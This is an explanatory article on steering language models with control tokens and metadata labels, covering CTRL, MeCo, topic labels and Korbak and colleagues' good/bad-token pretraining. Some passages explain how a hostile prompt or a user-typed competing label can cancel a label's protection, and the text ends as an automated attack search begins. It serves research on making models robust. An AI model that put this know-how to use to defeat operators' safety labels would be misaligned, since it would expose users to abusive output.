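# Control tokens and metadata labels for steering language models in fewer training stages

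## How a label changes what a language model writes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers usually shape its behaviour in stages, training it first on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, then on judgements about which answers people prefer. Another approach labels the text during training with, for example, the web address a page came from, a quality score, or a reserved symbol that stands for "good". Whoever runs the model afterwards picks a label and should get text of the matching kind. A control token is a label made of one reserved vocabulary item or a fixed string. Metadata labels give facts about a document, such as its domain, language or region.

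Some researchers hope to use labels to achieve in one training run what now takes several. To judge whether this could work, we need to know what the runs are, which of them a label could replace, and why a model sometimes follows the rest of the prompt instead of the label.

### The usual pipeline

Models read and write text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so that a vocabulary of fixed size can spell anything. At each position in a training document the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that really came next. Over a whole document, training maximises

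log p(text) = Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the positions in the text. To generate, software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer a question and stop. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B writes George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling rules and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences.

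That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on example responses and mostly teaches format and basic instruction following. Preference training then uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on those judgements, then reinforce the main model's responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the main model without a reward model, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example to a maths problem.

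### Counting training stages

A training stage is a separate optimisation run on the main model, with its own data or objective. Labelling a corpus and generating synthetic data take work, sometimes a lot, but they are counted separately from training stages.

By this definition, the classic RLHF recipe has three stages: pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. Training the reward model is an extra job but not an extra stage, because the reward model is a second network. Lambert also describes RLHF in three steps, but he assumes pretraining and counts SFT, reward model training and reinforcement learning. Published counts therefore can't be compared directly, and a claim to have removed "a stage" can mean different things. Replacing RLHF with DPO, for example, removes the reward model but still leaves three stages by the definition used here.

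Current pipelines tend to be longer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), by the OLMo Team, describes an open model that goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after pretraining. *Instella* (2025) starts from a finished chat model with a short context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its developers put this model through four more stages. They lengthen the window in two runs of 20 billion tokens each, the first on sequences of up to 64,000 tokens and the second on sequences of up to 256,000, and then repeat SFT and DPO.

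Only some of these runs affect behaviour. A "good" label might conceivably replace part of preference training, but it will not teach a model to read longer documents. Stages can overlap, though. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tests midtraining, an extra run between pretraining and SFT, on sequences of 256,000 tokens. The midtrained model came within about five points of a model with a dedicated long-context stage on texts up to 128,000 tokens, but fell 14 points short at 256,000. Midtraining provided much of the benefit of the long-context stage, but the developers still got better results at long lengths by keeping both.

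### Conditional training

Conditional training is ordinary next-token training on text with its label attached. The objective becomes

log p(text | label) = Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens, label)

and the optimiser needs no modification. The label is one more thing for the network to read, and because it carries information about the text, training rewards the network for using it. Abusive text can stay in the corpus under a "bad" label: the model learns from it, and the operator asks for the other kind.

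Labelling set-ups differ in whether the label counts in the loss and in how much text goes unlabelled. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) computed the loss on the text alone, so its models got no direct training in predicting labels. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) put a good or bad token before each sentence or line of code and included these tokens in the loss. This adds a term, log p(label | earlier text), to the objective, so the model learns to predict labels as well as to write text that matches them. Higuchi and colleagues blanked the label on half of their training strings. Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability, probably because unlabelled text would otherwise have been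 unfamiliar to it.

The method is older than today's large models. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a recurrent network on 2.8 million film-review sentences, each with six labels. Two labels came from the website's records and gave the review's score and whether its writer was a professional critic (or a user with a special badge). Simple rules supplied the other four, which were length, theme, whether the sentence was personal, and whether it was descriptive. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if adjectives made up at least 35% of it. The network received the labels as a vector alongside each word.

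Ficler and Goldberg's model relied on some labels more than others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It fell from 24.4 without labels to 23.3 with correct ones. When they deliberately gave the model wrong labels, flipping "personal" raised perplexity to 27.5 and flipping "descriptive" raised it to 27.2, but flipping "professional" raised it only to 25 and flipping the sentiment label only to 24.3, about the same as with no labels. The sentiment label was also unreliable, because every sentence inherited the score of the whole review, even a positive sentence in a negative review. Ficler and Goldberg suspect that this explains some of their failures, which seems plausible, since a model would learn to rely less on a label that is often wrong.

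*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. They trained a sequence model on records of an agent's states and actions, with a label at every step giving the total reward still to come. At test time the user specifies a target total reward, and the software subtracts each reward from the target as the agent collects it. In the simplest demonstration, the training data held only random walks on a graph, but the model produced shortest paths when asked for the highest possible total reward from each node. On a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks, the method averaged 74.7, where 100 is expert performance, against 63.9 for a leading conventional algorithm. On Atari, it was competitive on three of four games but far behind on Qbert, at 15.4 against 104.2.

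*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result of such training as a family of policies, one for each target return. In practice, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum, a label that no training example can have carried. This may well steer the model toward higher returns, but the conditional objective guarantees nothing about labels outside the data. Ficler and Goldberg faced a milder form of the problem and found that their model handled label combinations that were absent from training fairly well.

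Instead of labelling the data, developers can discard the unwanted part and train on the rest. Ficler and Goldberg compared the two approaches on film reviews. A model trained only on matching sentences often beat the labelled model when there were one or two style requirements and plenty of matching sentences, but the labelled model did better when there were more requirements and fewer matching sentences. Chen and colleagues found that imitating only the best-scoring part of the records could match or beat other methods where data was plentiful, and that their labelled model was usually competitive with imitating the best such subset. So a label doesn't obviously produce better text than training on a well-chosen subset, but it lets one model learn from all the data and leaves the choice of subset until later.

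### What happens without a label

A model that receives no label still has to allow for the different kinds of text it might be continuing. Its prediction is a weighted average over them:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, label) × p(label | context)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. The first factor is how text of a given kind would continue. The second is how probable that kind is, given everything on the page so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use this formula to explain why prompts can undo training. In their example a corpus mixes Wikipedia with Reddit, and a few Reddit-like sentences are enough to tip the model into writing like Reddit. Whoever writes the context controls the second factor. Often that is the user, or the author of a web page that the model happens to be reading.

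Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the training text is civil and 5% is abusive, and that an insult comes next with probability 0.001 in civil text and 0.2 in abusive text. With no label and nothing informative in the context, the chance of an insult is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.011, and nearly all of it comes from the abusive text. If the prompt instead opens with a hostile passage that is 40 times more likely to occur in abusive text than in civil text, the odds of abusive to civil go from 5:95 to 200:95. Abusive text is then about 68% probable, and the chance of an insult rises to 0.136.

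| Invented case | Probability that the text is abusive | Chance that an insult comes next |
|---|---|---|
| No label, neutral context | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| No label, hostile context | 0.68 | 0.136 |
| "Good" label, perfectly applied, either context | 0 | 0.001 |
| "Good" label on a tenth of abusive text, neutral context | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| "Good" label on a tenth of abusive text, hostile context | 0.17 | 0.036 |

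If the "good" label was applied perfectly, the chance of an insult stays at 0.001 however hostile the opening, because no abusive text carried that label. This is partly an artefact of the example, which assumes that civil text contains insults at the same rate whatever came before. In real civil text the rate depends on the context. A court report that has just quoted one insult, for example, is quite likely to quote another. The context appears in both factors of the formula, and fixing the label removes the context's influence only on the second.

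The last two rows are closer to practice because they allow for labelling mistakes. If a tenth of the abusive text is mislabelled "good", the label cuts the odds of abuse to a tenth, the hostile passage multiplies them by 40, and the probability of the insult is 0.036. That is about a quarter of the probability without a label and 36 times the probability with a perfect one. The hostile passage raises the probability about 17-fold under the imperfect label, compared with 12-fold without any label. If the labeller's mistakes don't depend on the context, the label reduces the odds by a fixed factor, which an attacker with enough room in the prompt can cancel. An opening that is 400 times more likely in abusive text would bring the probability back to 0.136.

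In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) offer the best support for this arithmetic in real models. They filled the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, with up to 128 questions and answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next yes-or-no question in the same voice. The probability stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off, as expected if every example adds to the log odds of the persona and later examples add less than earlier ones. They also added a vector to the model's internal activations (activation steering), which shifted the curve sideways, as a change in the starting odds would.

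Their fitted formula predicted held-out measurements with an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas. The held-out data came from other steering strengths on the same personas, so the result is weaker evidence about new behaviours. A good fit also does not show that the network carries out Bayes' rule internally, and the models were not trained with the kind of labels discussed here. The experiment does support the view, important for control, that a chat model that has been through the full training pipeline can behave steadily over a moderate amount of hostile context and then change rather suddenly.

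### Four ways to use a label when the model writes

Labelled training leaves open what happens to the label afterwards, and the protection it gives depends heavily on that.

**The operator sets the label.** Korbak and colleagues start each generation with the "good" token. In their tests on offensive language and personal data, they also set the probability of both label tokens to zero so that the model cannot switch to "bad" partway through. This fixes the label and removes the second factor, except for the labeller's errors. However, the label usually sits in the same stream of tokens as the user's text, so a user who can type a competing label may be able to override the operator's. Software can strip a reserved token from the user's text, but a label in ordinary words, or a web address like those CTRL (2019) used, is harder to keep out.

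**The model produces the label.** The model first predicts a label from the context, then writes text to match. If it draws the label from p(label | context), the result is exactly the mixture above and is just as exposed to a hostile prompt. But the label is now visible, so software can replace it or stop the generation when a warning label appears. The model must have been trained to predict labels, so it matters whether they count in the loss.

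Developers may train a model with labels and then use it without them, hoping that the labels improved the learning. Without a label, the model follows its default behaviour, which is a mixture of all the kinds of text it was trained on. Higuchi and colleagues tested this approach on strings from artificial grammars, which let them control how much information each label carried. Each grammar involved five choices between two sets of rules, giving 32 combinations, and the label identified some or all of the choices. The models predicted the next symbol much better when the label was present at test time. When it was absent, they did no better on average than a model trained without labels.

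On short prompts, the models trained with labels did far worse. Given the first five symbols of a string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time. The model whose labels revealed three of the five choices did so 7% of the time, and the model whose labels revealed all five never did. Given 25 symbols, both labelled models were ahead, with 88% and 83% against 82% for the unlabelled model. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same two factors. Labels make it easier for a model to learn how each kind of text continues, but give it less practice in working out which kind it is, and a short prompt mainly tests the second skill. Ordinary prose reveals its genre sooner than these grammars do, so the drop for real models might well be smaller, but the experiment used one small network on artificial data and can't show whether it is.

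**The label enters through a separate input.** Ficler and Goldberg's vector was already an input of this sort, although their work on film reviews involved no attacker. Castillo and colleagues build a dedicated network that reads only labels. The network that writes the text can read from it but cannot write to it, so a user's words cannot pose as a label. This changes the control channel, the route by which the label reaches the model, but leaves open who chooses the label's value. The operator can choose it. When nobody does, the model of Castillo and colleagues predicts labels for the next stretch of text from what it has written and read so far, so its output again depends on p(label | context).

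## Web addresses and source names as labels: CTRL and MeCo

Nearly every page in a web crawl comes with its address, which can serve as a label without any extra annotation. The address gives a lot of information about the text, since encyclopaedia articles, product reviews and forum arguments mostly appear on different sites. Developers normally discard it before training. CTRL, a model from 2019, kept source names and addresses so that users could steer the model's output. MeCo, a training method from 2025, keeps them mainly to make pretraining cheaper, though this also allows some steering.

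### CTRL

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They described it as the largest language model publicly released up to then, though it is small by present standards. They call their labels control codes. Salesforce, their employer, reported more than 50 of them in its announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*.

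The codes came from structure already present in the data, so nobody had to read and grade the text. Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books and Amazon's product reviews each had a code. Posts from 45 subreddits, Reddit's themed forums, carried codes such as Horror or Legal. *BOLD* (2021), a test of social bias in generated text, used CTRL with three codes, and traces Opinion to a forum for changing people's views and Thought to a forum for idle reflections. General web pages carried their full address, and a few codes named a task, such as translation.

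Keskar and colleagues cut their 140 GB of text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the start of each one, so that even the middle of a long book had its label. Finer codes, such as a review's star rating, appeared within the text where they applied. They then used ordinary conditional training, in a single stage of about two weeks. Because every sequence had a code, CTRL was never trained to write without one.

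Changing the code changed the output even when the opening words stayed the same. After "A knife", the Horror code produced a story with a weeping spider, and the Reviews code produced a four-star review from someone whose husband cuts his own meat. After "My neighbor is", the Relationships code produced a complaint about rude neighbours, and the Legal code produced a dispute over a swimming pool. With no opening words, the Reviews code with a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, while a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

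Addresses allowed the finest control, because users could make them up. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and varied the date in it. For September 2007 the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, for 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. Blair had left office in June 2007, so the model named the wrong prime minister for that date. Given an address ending in "star-spotted", the model wrote an astronomy story when the domain was CNN's and a story about a sighting of Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site's.

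All of this evidence consists of sample texts. Keskar and colleagues did not measure how often the model followed its code, so CTRL showed that source labels can steer a model, but not how reliably. Some samples also show that the prompt still influences the output. When they combined the Politics code with an opening in French, the model took its topic from the code and its language from the prompt. It continued in French about American immigration policy, although they had found no such posts in the training data.

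They also ran the model backwards, to ask which source a given passage most resembles:

p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) × p(code)

The CTRL paper gave every code the same starting probability, because the true proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. The result estimates how probable each kind of text is given the words so far, which a model without labels has to work out for itself. The estimate was sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Without the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three and a forum for simple explanations came first.

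### MeCo: addresses for most of the run, then none

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to modern web corpora in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method is called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

1. For the first 90% of training, software writes the site's domain above each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. The model reads the address but gets no training in predicting it, because the loss covers only the document. In preliminary tests, including the address in the loss slightly hurt later scores.
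3. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without addresses, so that it also works when nobody supplies one.

The main MeCo experiment used a model of 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a heavily filtered web corpus. The model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt. A standard model trained on the same amount of text averaged 55.7%. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, which is the basis for the claim that MeCo needs 33% less data. MeCo did not improve text prediction. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model trained on 160 billion tokens and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion.

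The gain was uneven. OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, rose by 5.2 points and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 3.3. Together they account for 8.5 of the 10 points MeCo gained across the ten benchmarks, and scores on three others fell. OpenBookQA is also noisy. During the standard run, its score was 50.2 after 48 billion tokens, 44.2 after 128 billion and 46.0 at the end.

Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of the standard run on three different sets of data, and the average score varied by about 0.1. This probably understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out the variation between runs started from scratch. MeCo gained 1.1 points on C4 and 0.8 on RefinedWeb, two less filtered corpora. On DCLM it gained 0.2 points at 600 million parameters, 0.6 at 3 billion and 0.6 at 8 billion,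 though the largest model was trained on only half as much text. MeCo did better in every comparison, so some benefit seems likely in this set-up, but the 33% figure comes from one model size and one corpus.

Gao and colleagues also compared MeCo with filtering out low-quality text. Keeping only the best 70% of a larger pool, as judged by a quality classifier, gave 56.0%, less than MeCo. They point out that this isn't quite a fair test of filtering, because the makers of DCLM had already used the same classifier to select its text.

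By the definition used here, MeCo has one training stage with a change of data near the end, although Gao and colleagues describe "two training stages". The cooldown continues from the model produced by the first part, with the same loss, optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps) and schedule for shrinking the size of each adjustment. It also fits within the original token budget. The only planned change is that the line with the web address is no longer included.

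MeCo produces a base model, so a developer who wants an assistant still has to run all the later training stages, though pretraining may require less text. Gao and colleagues did not study how MeCo's labels interact with supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

### When the label is missing

The cooldown exists because a model that always sees addresses comes to depend on them. When Gao and colleagues labelled every training document and then tested without labels, the average score fell to 50.3%, more than five points below standard training. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, dropped from 64.8% to 37.2%. Leaving 10% of the text unlabelled throughout training raised the average to 56.4%, close to the 56.7% from putting the unlabelled text at the end. A 20% cooldown did about as well as a 10% one, and a 30% cooldown did slightly worse.

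Higuchi and colleagues use artificial grammars to help explain what goes wrong. Their generator builds each string from a single start symbol in five rounds, replacing every symbol with two or three new ones each time, so a finished string has between 32 and 243 symbols. In each round it chooses between two sets of rules, and the label gives one, three or all five of these choices. The models trained with labels saw them on only half of their training strings, so they had just as much practice without labels.

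In tests without labels, the models' losses closely matched at individual positions as well as on average. At the tenth position, the loss was 0.7244 for the model trained without labels and 0.7248 for the one trained with full labels. The losses at the other positions checked were just as close.

They then used probes, which are small classifiers, to try to read from the networks' internal activations which rule sets had generated the string. With only the first five symbols, probes did no better than chance on the models whose labels named three or five choices, but much better on the model trained without labels. With 50 or 100 symbols the gap largely closed. Training with labels here made the model slower to recognise kinds of text, though one might have expected it to help.

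This fits the collapse on short prompts, where the model with full labels never completed a string correctly from five symbols. Less detailed labels did much less damage. The model whose label named only one choice scored 80% from five symbols and 88% from 25, the latter nearly seven points better than the model without labels. Full labels never gave a clear advantage. The model with full labels scored 74% from ten symbols, compared with 83% for the model without labels, and the two scored about the same from 25 or 50. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid labels that contain much more information than a typical prompt.

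Their explanation is that labels make a model better at continuing each kind of text and worse at recognising it, and that the two effects cancel out in the average loss. That is plausible for an average, but it is less clear why the losses should also match at each position, including the fifth, where completions went so badly wrong. One wrong symbol makes a whole string ungrammatical, so completion is a harsher test than prediction. Even so, it is hard to fully explain a fall from 81% to zero with no visible change in loss.

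It is also unclear how far the result applies to MeCo. Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled strings throughout training, whereas MeCo's cooldown ends training on unlabelled text alone, which exercises the skill that labels weaken. Gao and colleagues would probably not have noticed a milder form of the problem. Their main results all use prompts with five worked examples, which give a model plenty of context, and their zero-shot test, which uses no examples, has no standard model for comparison.

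Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) made that comparison on real text in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They labeled 90% of the documents and mixed labeled and unlabeled documents evenly throughout training. This version has no cooldown and therefore no second stage, so a developer can stop at any point and have a model that works without labels. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.8% over nine benchmarks, against 46.7% for standard training. With no examples, the advantage almost vanished, at 46.9% against 46.7%, but the model's score did not collapse.

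In the same study, Fan and colleagues also ran MeCo's recipe with the cooldown. It scored 46.7% with five examples, no better than standard training, and 46.2% without examples, slightly worse. They suggest that differences in data, model and benchmark software might explain why their result differs from Gao and colleagues'. Their own mixed version did benefit from addresses, reaching the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The two groups agree that addresses can speed up learning but disagree about the cooldown, which did slightly better than an even mix for Gao and colleagues and removed the gain for Fan and colleagues.

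### Which labels help, and where to put them

Fan and colleagues found at first that only web addresses sped up training. Educational quality scores did not, nor did labels that combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. Adding either of these to the web address cancelled the speedup.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) later traced this to coarse labels. The original quality label had only three levels, since the corpus excludes anything scored below 3 out of 5. They replaced it with a two-digit score and the fixed topics with free-form descriptions that a language model wrote for each document. Both finer labels helped. Fan and colleagues also tried placing labels after the document, where the loss includes the label, so the model has to sum up the document.

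| Label | Average score, label before the text | Average score, label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five empty tokens | 47.1 | not tested |

Putting either the address or the two-digit quality score before the text let the model match the standard result with 60 billion tokens. With the best labels after the text, the model needed 80 billion. Combining the address with the two-digit score sped up early training but gave no gain by the end. These differences are small, at most one point, but Fan and colleagues averaged three runs for every configuration that beat the baseline.

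Finer-grained quality labels did not work better when placed after the text. The model trained to predict two-digit scores did so very accurately, and Fan and colleagues think its training focused too much on this task. Probing results support this explanation, because the model's early layers held less information about a document's topic than those of the model that predicted three quality levels.

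The "five empty tokens" in the table are new vocabulary items with no meaning, and the same five precede every labelled sequence. They carry no information about a document, yet training with them recovered part of the gain. In the last layer, attention to the fourth token was lower for high-quality text than for poor text. The model seems to have used the tokens to store its own estimate of a text's quality. Part of the apparent benefit of metadata may therefore come from having somewhere to store such estimates.

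The label's wording doesn't seem to matter for efficiency either. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average score stayed at 56.7%. The labels apparently help by marking which documents belong together. Keeping only the address's ending, such as "org", lowered the score to 56.2%, and labelling only the most common sites also did worse than labelling all of them. Two- or three-word topics written by a language model did about as well as domains (56.6%), but generating them took about as much computing time as training the model.

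The two groups differ on how much of the address to keep. Gao and colleagues found the full address no better than the domain. In *Beyond URLs*, the full address scored 47.7%, the domain 47.2% and the rest of the path 46.9%. The opening "https://" drew most of the model's attention but did not improve its scores.

A developer who wants to steer a model as well as train it more efficiently needs to put meaningful labels before the text, even where other arrangements would make training just as efficient. A label that comes after the text can't influence it. A random string could only bring back a site the model had seen in training, whereas a readable address lets a user invent a new one.

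### Steering with an address or a topic

For each of their ten benchmarks, Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and put it in front of the questions. They did not try alternatives, to avoid tuning the addresses to the test. With the addresses, the MeCo model's score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the standard model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. The cooldown had evidently not erased what the MeCo model had learned about addresses.

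The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, www.factmonster.com, and 53.6% with that of boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum with a reputation for offensive posts. On the three other benchmarks tested, scores were also four to five points higher with the trivia address than with the forum address.

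In a test for harmful output, each model wrote 4,096 short texts, either with no prompt or with only en.wikipedia.org at the top. An automatic classifier scored the texts for toxicity. The MeCo model with Wikipedia's address scored several times lower than the standard model without it. The address also lowered the standard model's score, though by less. Web text mentions Wikipedia often enough that a model can presumably learn to associate the address with less toxic text without labels, so only part of the reduction comes from labelled training.

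In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found that topic labels, which had done nothing for the speed of training, were good for steering. They got the largest effects by exaggerating the label's influence. At every step the software runs the model twice, once with the label and once without, and combines the scores it gives each possible next token:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

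Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary labelled generation, and higher values make the text follow the label more strongly. The method needs a model that can generate text both with and without a label, so the unlabelled tenth of the training data is useful here too.

Fan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade continuations of 50 prompts about health and 50 about history on a scale of 1 to 10. For health prompts with a matching topic label, the labelled model scored 8.01 with no label, 8.26 with the label and 9.07 with the label exaggerated (γ = 1.5). The standard model stayed between 7.66 and 7.79 throughout. For history, the exaggerated label raised the labelled model's score from 5.35 to 7.15, while the plain label had no effect. When the label for history was a top quality score, however, the standard model did better, at 7.04 against 6.45. The grades come from a language model, and Fan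 and colleagues chose the γ value of 1.5 after comparing that model's scores at several settings.

Exaggerating the label's effect too much makes the model write falsehoods. One prompt combined the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. With γ at 1, the continuation began with his killers' fear for their power and then moved on to Roman clothing. With γ at 2, the reason became "his taste in makeup", and with γ at 4, his jewellery.

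### Country and continent labels

Web addresses can also indicate where a text comes from, which matters for questions whose answers depend on location. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, give the example of the school year, which starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with the web address, country and continent above each article, and compared them with models trained on the same articles without these labels.

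Mukherjee and colleagues' benchmark includes 1,700 questions that don't name a country. Each has one correct answer for a target country and another for a contrast country. They checked whether the model's preference between the two answers shifted correctly when the country in the label changed. A model that had never trained with labels, but had the country in its prompt, switched correctly on 6.04% of pairs at 1 billion parameters and 21.36% at 3 billion. Training with labels raised these rates to 7.78% and 24.13%.

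Labelled training helped modestly, adding 1.7 points at the smaller model size and 2.8 at the larger, while tripling the model's size added about 15. Even the best model failed to switch for three-quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues also report accuracy gains of 6.7 and 9.2 points on these questions, but these come from comparing a model with labels in both training and testing to one with labels in neither. They therefore include the benefit of telling the model which country the question is about.

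The labels gave a more consistent advantage in predicting text. With labels, a single 1-billion-parameter model trained on news from all four continents had lower perplexity on each continent's news. Models trained on one continent's news did best with labels in both training and testing, worst with labels in neither, and in between with labels in only one. Having labels at test time seemed to matter more than having them in training.

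### What these experiments leave open about attacks

None of the experiments described here used adversarial prompts. Gao and colleagues' toxicity test contained no user text, so it shows what the model tends to write when given only a reputable web address. The experiments don't show whether Wikipedia's address would still reduce toxic output after a page of abuse or a direct request for something harmful.

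Source labels may not reliably prevent harmful output. Anyone who can write the prompt can use an address to steer the model, as the results with boards.4chan.org suggest, and MeCo's label is ordinary text, whereas Fan and colleagues at least wrap theirs in two reserved tokens. A source is also only a rough guide to harm. Wikipedia quotes slurs and threats in its articles about them, so a model can write offensive text that still fits a Wikipedia label. Exaggerating the label's effect might make the model follow it more closely despite a hostile prompt, but nobody in these studies tried this, and the Caesar example suggests that it could make the model much less accurate.

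## Good and bad tokens throughout pretraining

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled text by whether it was acceptable instead of by where it came from. They used a program to score every sentence or line of the training data, marked each one with a "good" or "bad" token depending on whether its score passed a threshold, and trained the model on all of it. They also compared using labels throughout pretraining with using them only towards the end, which is directly relevant to the claim that labels can save a training stage.

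### Scoring the text

Korbak and colleagues kept unwanted text in the pretraining data and labelled it. They worried that deleting it would deprive the model of useful knowledge, make it less robust and amplify social biases. They also decided against training on the text without labels and correcting the model later, because large models tend to retain what they learned in pretraining.

They studied three kinds of unwanted output, each with its own automatic scorer.

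| Unwanted output | Scorer | Score | Counts as "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | Probability that the sentence is toxic | Probability above about 0.0006 |
| Personal data | Scrubadub, which looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items | Items per character | Any item |
| Untidy Python code | pycodestyle, which checks code against PEP 8, Python's style guide | Violations per character | Any violation |

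The toxicity threshold is surprisingly strict. A sentence apparently counted as "good" only if Detoxify put its chance of toxicity below 0.06%, so the "bad" label probably covered a lot of harmless text. Erring in this direction is sensible because a harmless sentence labelled "bad" does little damage, while an abusive sentence labelled "good" teaches the model to write abuse when asked for good text.

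Labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better than putting one label at the start of a document, as CTRL did. This is consistent with the trouble Ficler and Goldberg had with film reviews, where they labelled every sentence with the score of the whole review.

Each model had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The text came from Python files on GitHub for the style task and from a public collection of mostly English text for the other tasks. That is about the right amount for a model of this size, but both the model and the dataset were already tiny by 2023 standards.

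### The rival objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways to use the same scores, and with ordinary pretraining.

Filtering discards documents whose average score is too poor and repeats the rest until the model has trained on the full 3.32 billion tokens. Unlikelihood training keeps the bad text. On good sentences the model trains as usual to raise log p(token), and on bad ones it trains to raise log(1 − p(token)), which makes the tokens in those sentences less probable.

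The other two methods adjust how much the model learns from each piece of text. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a sentence's contribution to training by

weight = exp(reward / β)

where the reward is the score with its sign reversed and β controls how much the reward matters. Advantage-weighted regression uses the same formula, but subtracts the model's own running estimate of the reward, so that a sentence counts for more when it turns out better than the preceding text suggested.

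Both weighted methods did rather poorly, perhaps partly because of the weighting formula. For toxicity, the reward lies between −1 and 0, and the tuning process selected β = 1. Under reward-weighted regression, even the most toxic sentence possible gets a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37, so the model still learns to imitate toxic text at over a third of the normal strength.

### Results without an attacker

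To test the models, Korbak and colleagues had each one write 4,096 short texts with no prompt except the "good" token for models trained to use it. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011, about 13 times lower, after conditional training. The score was still falling when training ended. Conditional training also did best on personal data, but filtering produced tidier code.

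The scorers that labelled the training data also graded the output. A model trained this way learns Detoxify's scoring, including its mistakes, and a test that uses Detoxify can't detect those mistakes. The measured drop in toxicity is large enough that some of it must be real, but human readers might have found a smaller one.

The labels did little damage to general ability in English. After fine-tuning on each task in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, models trained with toxicity labels averaged 71.4 and those trained with personal-data labels averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1 for ordinary training. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Conditionally trained models were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, but their texts used a somewhat narrower range of words.

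For code, however, the methods that used feedback generally scored below ordinary training on HumanEval, which runs models' short Python programs against tests. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two weighted methods. Yet filtering had looked the most damaging to coding ability on another measure, which compared each model's predictions with text written by a larger OpenAI model. Models score better on that measure the more they resemble a conventionally trained model, so HumanEval is probably the better guide to whether the code works.

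### Ten rounds of automated attack

Korbak and colleagues then used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to search for prompts that would make the models misbehave.

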